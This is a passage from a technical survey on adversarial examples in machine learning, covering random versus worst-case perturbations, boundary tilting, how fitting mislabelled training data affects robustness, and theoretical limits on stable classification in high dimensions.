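Random changes ten times as large, however, caused errors far more often than the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 draws near a flat boundary should cause errors on at most about 0.02% of the images, but they did so on 41%. One likely reason is that the attack overstated the distance to the boundary because it tried only one direction per image. If the true distance were half as large, 2,000 draws would usually produce a few errors. Curved boundaries could also make errors more common.

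Ford and colleagues treat errors under noise as a sign of nearby adversarial examples, while Sutton and colleagues warn that noise can miss them completely. They differ because they hold different quantities fixed as images get larger. Ford and colleagues fix the amount of noise per pixel, so the part directed at the boundary stays the same size, and so does the error rate. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise, so that part shrinks as 1/√*d* and the errors vanish. For this reason, they note that their result needs care when the noise has a fixed maximum norm. They also show that the effect depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. Without that gap, random changes in their model keep causing errors however high the dimension.

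Training on noisy images is similarly inefficient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digit images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, and gradient-sign examples still caused error rates of 86% to 90%, compared with 89% without the noise. Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that noisy training moderately improved stability, but less than training on adversarial examples did.

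### Isolated pockets or broad half-spaces

We can't tell from the rarity of errors under random noise whether they lie in "pockets", as Szegedy and colleagues described, or fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. A half-space is unlimited in extent, but if its boundary is 0.5 away from an image, only about one in 3.5 million noisy copies at σ = 0.1 will land in it.

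Goodfellow and colleagues followed a harmful direction from one digit past the boundary, and the wrong labels persisted because the scores for the ten classes changed in nearly straight lines. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.05 to a CIFAR-10 test image. The noise caused errors about 1.7% of the time, each about 2.8 from the original. They then averaged many of these misclassified images, which cancelled whatever the images did not have in common. The average was only 0.33 from the original but was still misclassified. The nearest error their search found was 0.12 from the original, and the flat-boundary formula gives 0.11. If the errors had come from scattered pockets, they would have had little in common, and their average should have been classified correctly.

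There is also a mathematical reason to read the noise results this way. Among all regions that catch a given share of Gaussian noise, the half-space leaves the typical noisy image furthest from an error. Ford and colleagues found that five networks came close to this limit, so their errors under noise were arranged about as harmlessly as possible. (The same piece of geometry is behind some theorems about whether stable classifiers are possible at all.)

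A flat boundary does not fit every case. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the class at a distance of 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 at which a targeted attack reached it. But an untargeted attack produced the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary that near would send 38% of the noisy copies across it. Unless noise produced "indri" that often, the "indri" region must be much narrower than a half-space. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites other adversarial examples that violate the assumption of local linearity, and notes that less linear classifiers have not been more robust.

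Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise images, adjusted each until the network was confident that it showed, say, a cat, and counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in about 10. Across 18 networks, those with lower adversarial error had classes of lower dimension, but even the most robust had classes with about 250 dimensions.

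This shows that almost any image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat", which a person would not expect from looking at the images or at the training photographs. It is weaker evidence that the "cat" regions are broad, because tiny pockets spread densely through the whole space would give the same count, with one near each random starting image. The main evidence for broad regions comes from the experiments that continue past the boundary or average the errors.

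### Is linearity enough?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the linear argument on the grounds that more pixels need not make a classifier easier to fool. When an image has more pixels, the chosen change moves the score further, but the score of the unaltered image may grow just as fast. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which gave over 50 times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had a test error of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel (0.16 root-mean-square).

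They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, using images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Training gives near-zero weights to the pixels on the left and equal weights to those on the right. An image reaches the boundary only when its whole right half is turned grey, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. Although the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, any change that fools it also changes the picture's meaning.

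In Tanay and Griffin's view, vulnerability depends on how the boundary is tilted relative to the data. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are practically always black, so a classifier can give them any weights without affecting its answers on real digits. If the weights are large, though, slightly brightening the corners will change the label. The same applies to any combination of pixels that hardly varies in the data. In one of their examples, the data's variance is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the inputs, but it cuts the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) shows that as the boundary of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s tilts further, accuracy on natural digits stays the same, but smaller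 and smaller changes are enough to change the label.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues replied in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They agree that the original argument overstated the effect of dimension, because it assumed that weights stay the same size when *d* grows. Networks normally start training with random weights of size about 1/√*d*. The contributions of an unaltered image's pixels then largely cancel, which keeps its score in a steady range as *d* grows. The contributions of a chosen change all add up, so it moves the score by about ε × *d* × 1/√*d* = ε√*d*. The paper proves that this growth holds at the start of training for most standard network designs.

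The two sides describe different weights. In the half-black, half-white example, every pixel that counts pushes the score in the same direction, so the image's own contributions add up as fully as the attacker's changes do. With random weights, the image's contributions partly cancel, and only the attacker's changes add up fully. Trained networks could in principle resemble either case.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of image size by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side and training a network at each size. They enlarged the images by copying pixels, which added no new information, and accuracy was the same at every size. But the gradients grew in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, and the networks became easier to fool. With increasingly strong adversarial training, this dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared.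 So small changes can add up because of linearity, and they do add up with the weights that ordinary training gives these networks.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest tilting to overfitting, which stronger regularisation would correct. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that overfitting is the full explanation. The study used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes, and training that approximated an unlimited supply of data. Ordinary test errors gathered near the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult, but adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere. When the researchers allowed only changes that resulted in images the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. This fits the idea that the learned boundary lies close to the data in directions in which the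 data don't vary, but overfitting a small sample is an unlikely cause because the network trained on so much data.

### Random, worst-case and meaning-level changes

A random test estimates what share of the changes around an input cause an error, while a worst-case search looks for the nearest one. Improving one result need not improve the other. An MNIST network from 2017 was trained on adversarial examples and became stable to small worst-case changes, apparently because it treated each pixel as either black or white. Ford and colleagues found that it handled noise worse than an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 78% under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for the ordinary network, and 28% under noise that corrupted a fifth of the pixels, compared with 81%.

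Fog, a new camera angle or a reworded question changes an input in a way people can describe, and usually by far more than any budget ε. Stability to small changes is weak evidence of stability to these larger ones. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples lowered accuracy from 86% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast and from 77% to 44% under the heaviest fog, although it helped with blur and most kinds of noise.

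The appropriate measure depends on the conditions the model will face. Someone defending a spam filter has to assume that an opponent will search for the worst case. For a camera with a noisy sensor, the average matters more, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method for such cases that aims for stability under most changes rather than all of them. Djiré and colleagues look for memorisation using meaning-level prompt edits, which a model can pass even when a worst-case search would find a failure close by. An adversarial example that took thousands of gradient steps to find is also poor evidence that the model would fail if a person reworded the question.

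## Does fitting mislabelled examples make a model fragile?

A model that fits every training label is wrong at every mislabelled example. If a new input lies close to one of those examples, an attacker can cause an error with a small change that moves the input there. This argument doesn't depend on whether the model is linear or how its layers are arranged, and it would explain why errors can be rare and still lie close to many inputs. How much fragility it explains depends on how close real inputs are to mislabelled examples and how the model classifies the points between them.

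### Wrong answers near every point

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, studied classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly and whose test error still approaches the lowest possible value as the number of training examples grows. One classifier takes a weighted vote among the training points nearest to an input. A training point's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it, so the classifier always predicts that point's label there. A short distance away, the other neighbours can outvote it. Each wrong label therefore determines the prediction only in a small region around its training point, which the researchers call a basin of attraction.

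A basin can have very little volume and still extend far. Another of their rules divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training points at the corners, and its prediction changes linearly between corners. If one corner has a wrong label, the rule is wrong on a half-scale copy of the simplex at that corner. The copy reaches halfway to every other corner, but in d dimensions it fills only 1/2ᵈ of the simplex, which is a quarter of a triangle and less than a thousandth of a ten-dimensional simplex.

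The theorem assumes that inputs can fall anywhere in a bounded region and that every recorded label has some chance of being wrong. For any distance ε > 0, the probability that every point in the region lies within 2ε of a point the classifier gets wrong approaches 1 as the number of training examples grows. Even so, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong goes to zero.

The proof covers the region with finitely many balls of radius ε. Each new training example has some chance of landing in a given ball with a wrong label, so with enough examples every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one. The classifier fits every label, so it is wrong at these examples. Every point in the region shares a ball with one of them and is therefore at most 2ε from an error. In the limit the errors are rare but dense, much as Szegedy and colleagues had guessed in 2013. They become dense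 for any classifier that fits the labels exactly, but whether the test error vanishes depends on the choice of classifier.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 training points fall at random between 0 and 1, the correct label is always "plus", and 5% of the points are labelled "minus". A model that fits every label is wrong at about 50 points, and a new input lies on average about 0.01 from the nearest of them. If the model is wrong only within a millionth of each of these points, its test error is 0.01%, but its adversarial error is about 63% when an adversary can move the input by up to 0.01 and 95% when the limit is 0.03. With ten times as much data, the nearest wrong point would be ten times closer on average.

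The example works so well because it has only one dimension. If the 50 mislabelled points are scattered over a square instead, a budget of 0.01 in the maximum norm puts only about 2% of fresh inputs within reach of one. In a ten-dimensional cube, practically no fresh inputs are within reach. The theorem still holds there, but it requires an enormous number of training examples.

### Corrupted labels on MNIST

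Real data aren't spread evenly over a cube, and Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of the result for clustered data. Suppose a set of balls of radius ε/2 together hold a share *c* of all inputs, and each ball holds at least some minimum share and contains only one class. Once the training set is large enough for every ball to receive a mislabelled example, any model that fits it exactly has an adversarial error of at least *c* at budget ε. With 100 equally full balls that hold all the data, and 5% label noise, about 18,400 examples are enough for every ball to receive a mislabelled one with 99% probability.

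To test whether fitting mislabelled examples makes a network fragile, researchers built an artificial task from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each example was one of these images with random noise added to its pixels. They flipped a share of the 4,000 training labels, trained a small network and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 0.25. When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each class were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. Stronger pixel noise let the network tell individual examples apart and fit the flipped labels, and adversarial error then rose faster than test error. With a pixel variance of 1, adversarial error rose sharply while test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label-flipping rates.

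As the argument predicts, most of the adversarial examples also lay close, in the network's last hidden layer, to mislabelled training examples with the same wrong label. After 20 training iterations, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted everything. This is good evidence that fitting mislabelled examples causes the fragility, although the task has only two underlying images. On the full MNIST dataset, Sanyal and his co-authors gave random labels to an increasing share of the training images, and again adversarial error rose sharply while test error grew much more slowly.

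Mislabelled examples can make a model fragile only if it can fit them. Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with inputs near whole numbers, where the correct label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number have an odd sum. A classifier limited to rules of this form must give all inputs near one whole number the same label. It can't fit a few wrong labels among them, so it uses the majority label, and its test and adversarial error are both zero. A classifier made of arbitrary intervals can place a tiny interval around each mislabelled example. It has zero training and test error, but its adversarial error is at least 10%.

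### How many examples would the explanation need?

Real images may not form dense clusters of a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption. Their theorem uses a covering number *N*, which is the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover a chosen region *C* of the input space. Let μ(*C*) be the share of inputs that fall in *C*, and suppose that

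$$n \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the *n* noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(*C*)/4.

Some of the *N* balls may hold so few inputs that no training example lands in them. The proof therefore discards every ball that holds less than 1/(2*N*) of the inputs. There are at most *N* such balls, so together they hold less than half of the inputs. Each remaining ball holds enough inputs to receive a mislabelled example. The bound is a quarter rather than a half because the proof counts only the more common class.

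For MNIST, the theorem requires an impossibly large number of examples. With a budget of 0.2 in the maximum norm, the balls have radius 0.1. Paleka and Sanyal estimate the covering number *N* by dividing 1 by the radius for each of the 784 pixels and multiplying the results, which gives 10⁷⁸⁴, and *n* would have to be at least that large. This estimate is higher than necessary, because a ball in the maximum norm is a cube, here with sides of 0.2, so five per pixel are enough and *N* is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. With either count, the theorem can't explain an effect that Sanyal and colleagues had already observed with 50,000 training images.

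Digits fill only a tiny part of the cube, so a smaller region *C* would need fewer balls. If the data varied in only *k* directions, *N* would grow roughly as (1/ε)ᵏ. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea on earlier results for CIFAR-10, in which a network had an adversarial error of about 80% both at a budget of 0.001 with 70% label noise and at a budget of 0.004 with 10% noise. If the errors came from mislabelled images within the budget, quadrupling the budget would have to offset a sevenfold drop in noise. That requires 4ᵏ = 7, so *k* would be about 1.4, which is surely too low for photographs of ten kinds of object.

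A model can fit label noise almost harmlessly, so no proof can close the gap without assuming more about the data or the model. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. The correct label depends on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2. Their classifier returns the recorded label at each training point and the correct label everywhere else. In high dimensions, two random points on the sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so a perturbation smaller than 0.25 can hardly ever move a new input onto a training point. Few inputs lie near the true boundary, so adversarial error goes to zero as *d* grows, even with 1.01ᵈ training examples. For *d* = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, that is about 19 trillion examples.

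Training would not find this classifier, which already contains the correct rule and makes exceptions only at single points. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that wrong labels do much wider damage in ordinary networks. In their illustration, the data lie along a line in a plane. One classifier makes a point-sized exception for each wrong label, which leaves few inputs vulnerable. Another makes a T-shaped exception, narrow where it crosses the line and broad just above it. The T causes hardly any errors on the line, but every input under its bar is only a small upward step from an error. With T-shaped exceptions, about 1/η training examples, enough to include a few wrong labels, make a substantial share of all inputs vulnerable.

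If networks behave like this, a few mislabelled examples can do damage far away from them, in directions where the data don't vary. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the dimension and the number of units. The explanation for MNIST would then depend on both the wrong labels and how networks classify the points around them.

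### Human mistakes and random mistakes

The experiments so far used labels corrupted at random. To test whether human mistakes have the same effect, Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by majority vote of three annotators. These labels were wrong for about 9% of the CIFAR-10 images and 40% of the CIFAR-100 images. The researchers trained networks to fit all of these labels, and compared them with networks that had fitted random errors at the same rates. On both datasets, the networks that had fitted random errors had higher adversarial error. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

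Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 10 common groups and the other half to 10,000 rare ones. A wrong label in a common group can endanger up to 5% of all inputs, while one in a rare group can endanger at most 0.005%. They proved that, in a model of this kind, label noise spread over all the groups causes substantial adversarial error in every classifier that fits the data exactly, while the same amount of noise confined to the rare groups can be fitted with very little adversarial error.

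They also found that the CIFAR-10 images that people mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than average, and they take this as a sign that the images are unusual. The finding supports the explanation only if the scores were computed with the original labels, since a wrong label alone raises an example's score.

Random labelling mistakes are nearly as harmful as mistakes an attacker places to do the most harm. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random errors cause at least half as much adversarial error as an attacker's errors at the same rate, if the perturbation budget is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Experiments with randomly flipped labels are therefore likely to exaggerate the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes.

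### Noise in regression

In regression, a model predicts a number instead of a class. The noise is the difference between the recorded value and the true average value for that input. A model's ordinary risk is its average squared error on fresh inputs. Its adversarial risk is the average of the largest squared error that changing each input within the budget can produce.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, analysed linear regression with more parameters than training examples, using the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest Euclidean norm. Under standard conditions for benign overfitting, and with noise that is not too small, this fit's ordinary risk goes to zero as the number of training examples grows, but its adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed perturbation size. Fitting noise makes the norm of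 the coefficients large. This norm is the Lipschitz constant of a linear model, so an input change of size ε can move the prediction by ε times the norm.

A simple case shows how this can happen without much effect on ordinary predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with noise of variance 1, and each input has 100,000 faint features of variance 0.001 that are unrelated to the quantity being predicted. These features differ so much from one example to the next that the model can use them to fit each example's noise separately. On a fresh input, the resulting contributions almost cancel, and they add only about 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 to the squared error. But the squared norm of the coefficients is about

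$$\frac{\text{examples} \times \text{noise variance}}{\text{total variance of the faint features}} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 1}{100{,}000 \times 0.001} = 10$$

so an attacker with a budget of 1 can add about 10 to the squared error. That budget is only a tenth of the typical size of the faint part of an input.

Without noise, the smallest exact fit is a projection of the true coefficients, so its norm can't be larger than theirs and the model stays stable. All of the growing fragility in this setting therefore comes from fitting noise. Hao and Zhang also considered ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Under further conditions, any penalty that keeps adversarial risk bounded makes ordinary risk worse than that of the exact fit by a factor that grows without limit. They also proved that a result similar to the one for exact fits holds for very wide two-layer networks whose weights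 barely move during training.

These results concern particular ways of fitting the data, and another method might fit the same noise more safely. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, derived a limit that applies to every method. They allow a tolerance *t*, the largest gap that a model may leave between its prediction and the recorded value at any training point, so *t* = 0 means an exact fit. Inputs are spread over the whole of a *d*-dimensional cube, and β measures how smooth the true function is. For the least favourable true function, the adversarial risk of any such model is at least a constant times

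$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} \;+\; n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} \;+\; \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\ \|x_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-t\big)_+^2\,dx$$

where ξᵢ is the noise in example *i*, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Models that don't fit the noise face the ε term, because the true value changes slightly within the budget, and the *n* term, which is the ordinary error of learning from *n* examples. Only fitting the training values adds the integral. An attacker can move an input to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise, and the model's prediction there will be off by nearly that much. Peng and Yang also constructed models that reach this limit up to a constant factor.

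A model that stops just short of an exact fit still has the extra term. For Gaussian noise, the largest of *n* noise values is around √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for 1,000 examples. The extra term becomes negligible for all budgets only when the tolerance is roughly this large, and at that tolerance the model hardly has to fit the noise. In a simulation with one input variable, 80 training points and a noise variance of 0.5, tighter fits did much worse under attack. The table gives the median squared errors.

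| Method | Largest gap allowed at a training point | Error without attack | Error with a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, which smooths the data | no limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, altered at the training points | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, altered more | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with unlimited weight near each point | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Value of the nearest training point | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
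| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The altered curves differ from the smooth one at most at 80 isolated points, so their ordinary error is the same. Allowing a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.91 at those points more than doubled the error under attack.

More data can make an exact fit more vulnerable to attack. With a fixed attack budget, a larger training set puts more training points within reach of each input, and the largest noise value among them tends to grow. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. With enough data, an exact fit does worse under attack than a model that predicts zero for every input. In another simulation, with a budget of 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples lowered the adversarial risk of the smooth local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the risk of the version that fits every point exactly from 1.233 to 2.246.

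A neural network that predicted cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower showed a similar pattern. It was trained on 300 cars, and the noise was the natural variation among similar cars. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its adversarial error, with each variable allowed to change by up to a tenth of its range, rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Adversarial error rose less when the network used all the available variables.

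Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. For images, however, their bound is very weak. When few training points are within reach of a new input, the extra term in the bound is proportional to *n*εᵈ, which is 50,000/10⁷⁸⁴ for 50,000 images of 784 pixels and a budget of 0.1. The theorem assumes that the data are spread over the whole cube, and in so many dimensions this leaves practically no training point within reach. The bound is most informative for problems with few variables, such as the car example.

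### A trained model that fits noise and stays stable

The stable classifier on the sphere was built by hand, but training can also produce a model that fits noise with little loss of robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies inputs from two clouds centred on opposite points, where a small share of the labels, at most η, are wrong. Chen, Cao and Gu fit a linear classifier by adversarial training, which uses worst-case perturbed versions of the examples. They proved that the classifier's test error and adversarial error can both come close to η even though it fits all the noisy labels. Fresh data has noisy labels too, and disagreeing with them counts as an error, so η is about the best result possible, and almost no correctly labelled input is vulnerable.

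The result requires a moderate budget, clouds that are far enough apart, and a dimension larger than about *n*². In experiments with 50 training examples and 10% label noise, training error was zero, and both test and adversarial error fell steadily towards 10% as the dimension grew. Both errors started to rise again when the distance between the clouds grew too slowly with the dimension. Two-layer networks showed similar trends.

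Hao and Zhang see no conflict with their own theorem, because the noise in this setting is low. Whether noise counts as low depends on the total variance of the features that absorb it. With the faint features above, fitting the noise of 1,000 examples gave the coefficients a squared norm of about 10. Chen and colleagues would need more than a million features for 1,000 examples, and if each had a variance of about 1, the same calculation would give a squared norm of at most 0.001. The training points would also be more than 1,000 apart, while the budget stays below a fixed constant. A wrong label in such a setting hardly affects the predictions for inputs around other training points.

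Fitting mislabelled examples does little harm when each example has strong features of its own. It does much more harm when the model must put large weights on faint features to fit them, or when new inputs lie close to mislabelled examples. Real images probably fall somewhere in between. Most of their variation lies in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which leaves many faint directions for a network to use.

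### Fragility without label noise

In ordinary image datasets, wrong labels probably account for only a small part of the fragility. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, people mislabelled about 4,500 training images, and fitting those errors hardly raised adversarial error compared with training on the original labels. The original labels contain mistakes too, but they are unlikely to be the main cause if 4,500 more make so little difference.

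Networks and simpler models can also be fragile without fitting wrong labels. The wave model of Narang and colleagues and the artificial task of Kindermans and Staats contained no wrong labels, and the most fragile of the linear MNIST classifiers from 2013 did not fit its training data exactly. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that removing noisy labels would not be enough to make networks robust, and attributed part of the problem to a preference for simple decision boundaries.

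A failure near an input is poor evidence that the model memorised that input, even when a fitted wrong label caused the failure. In that case, the model memorised the mislabelled example, and the correctly labelled inputs near it became fragile. The model may never have seen most of those inputs.

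## Could any model fit its data exactly and be stable around almost every input?

If a network that fits its training data exactly is fragile, either no stable exact fit exists or training doesn't find one. For standard image datasets, a very simple rule fits every training label and is stable around every training image. It is harder to settle whether any model could also be accurate and stable around almost every new image. The arguments that this is impossible rest on assumptions that real images don't seem to meet, and the arguments that it is possible rely on more knowledge of the classes than a training set provides.

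### A stable exact fit for separated classes

Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that some classifier is then right about every input and stable within *r* of it. For two classes, X⁺ and X⁻, it returns the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^-) - \text{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}$$

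where dist is the distance from *x* to the nearest member of a class. If *x* belongs to X⁺, its distance to X⁺ is zero and its distance to X⁻ is at least 2*r*, so *f*(*x*) is at least 1. A step shorter than *r* lowers the distance to X⁻ by less than *r* and raises the distance to X⁺ by less than *r*. The score therefore stays above zero, and the prediction doesn't change. The Lipschitz constant of *f* is at most 1/*r*.

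If we use only the training examples of each class in this formula, we get the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives every input the label of the closest training example. This rule fits every training label and is stable around each training example up to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The table gives the distances Yang and colleagues measured, in the maximum norm on pixel values from 0 to 1.

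| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The researchers set aside a few images that no classifier can fit, such as duplicates with conflicting labels. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images for this reason. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour rule is stable within 0.106 of every training image, more than three times the usual perturbation budget, even though it also fits the dataset's mislabelled images. So neither fitting the data exactly nor fitting this dataset's wrong labels forces a model to be unstable around its training images.

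The nearest-neighbour rule can still misclassify new images. If a test photograph of a dog is 0.22 from the nearest training cat and 0.25 from the nearest training dog, the rule calls it a cat. The classifier in the theorem avoids this error because it measures distances to every possible dog and cat. Yang and colleagues point out that the two match only when the training data are unlimited or the full extent of each class is known. They also note that some dogs and cats may be closer together than any pair in the datasets, though such pairs must be rare. As a demonstration, they built neural networks that were both accurate and stable on some of these datasets, but left open how existing training methods could produce such networks.

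### A small error rate on a high-dimensional sphere

The main argument for impossibility comes from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied an artificial task with two classes. The inputs in one class lie on a sphere of radius 1, and those in the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

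$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and *d* is the dimension.

Suppose that *d* is 500 and that the model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are furthest from the other points when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. Let the first coordinate run along the line through the poles, with the equator at 0 and the pole at 1. For a random point on the sphere, this coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√500 = 0.045, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the points must start 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at 0.104. A typical point is therefore only about 0.10 from an error, although two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart. As an angle, the distance to the cap is about 6 degrees, compared with about 78 degrees for a cap with 1% of the surface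 of an ordinary sphere in three dimensions.

Lowering the error rate raises the limit very slowly. An error rate of one in ten million raises it only from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million fresh ones. They still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 by searching along the inner sphere. They then trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the formula allows.

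The theorem applies only to models that make errors. A rule that classifies inputs by whether they are more than 1.15 from the centre makes none, and it is stable within 0.15 of every point on both spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues gave unlimited data to a network whose hidden units square their inputs, it also learned a boundary with no errors on either sphere. With a million training points, the same design learned a boundary that was wrong in more than 300 of 500 directions, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect stable classifier for this task from a modest amount of data.

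*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to any data with "concentration of measure", meaning that every region with a fixed share of the data lies close to nearly all the rest. On such data, no classifier with an error rate of, say, 1% can be stable around most inputs. This instability comes from the remaining errors and doesn't depend on how the model was built or whether it fits its training data exactly.

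### How spread out must the data be?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived limits that hold even for a classifier with no errors. Take inputs on a sphere of radius 1 and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. Let *V* be the highest density of that class, as a multiple of the density it would have if it covered the whole sphere evenly. The share of its members that the classifier gets wrong, or that are within ε of a different prediction, is at least

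$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

If two classes each fill half of a sphere in 500 dimensions, *V* is 2. With a budget of 0.2, at least 99.99% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable. But the two classes touch at the equator, and nearly every point is close to the equator, so some of the theorem's adversarial examples actually belong to the other class.

The limit also depends heavily on *V*. In the same example, it falls to zero once the class is about 35,000 times as dense as an even spread. In 500 dimensions, a class that evenly fills the cap starting 0.18 from the equator is about that dense, so moving two classes slightly apart is enough to make the theorem uninformative.

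Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for points in a cube, which is how images are usually stored, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. If the images of one class evenly filled half of the cube, at least 87% of them would be misclassified or vulnerable to a change of Euclidean norm 0.5, regardless of the number of pixels. However, a random point in the cube looks like television static, while real images occupy a tiny part of the cube at very high density because their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

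Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers were no easier to fool on enlarged digits, and Shafahi and colleagues proved that the same holds for the best possible classifier. If each MNIST pixel becomes a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the Euclidean norm of the change needed to fool that classifier doubles, and so does the norm of the image. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. Enlarged MNIST digits with 3,136 pixels were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values, with and without adversarial training.

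Stable classification is possible only if the data are highly concentrated. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that if any classifier has low adversarial error, at least one class must have nearly all its members in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. A member is safe from perturbations of size up to ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume lies that deep. For example, shrinking a ball of radius 1 to radius 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

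Pal and colleagues also proved the converse for concentrated classes that stay far enough apart. In one of their examples, two classes lie on a sphere. Members of the small class are all within 0.1 of a fixed point, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the large class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. In high dimensions, an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.01 can get only the outermost tenth of the small class and a negligible share of the large one misclassified, so adversarial error is about 5%. The limit of Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative here because the density of the small class has no maximum.

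### What the limits are for real images

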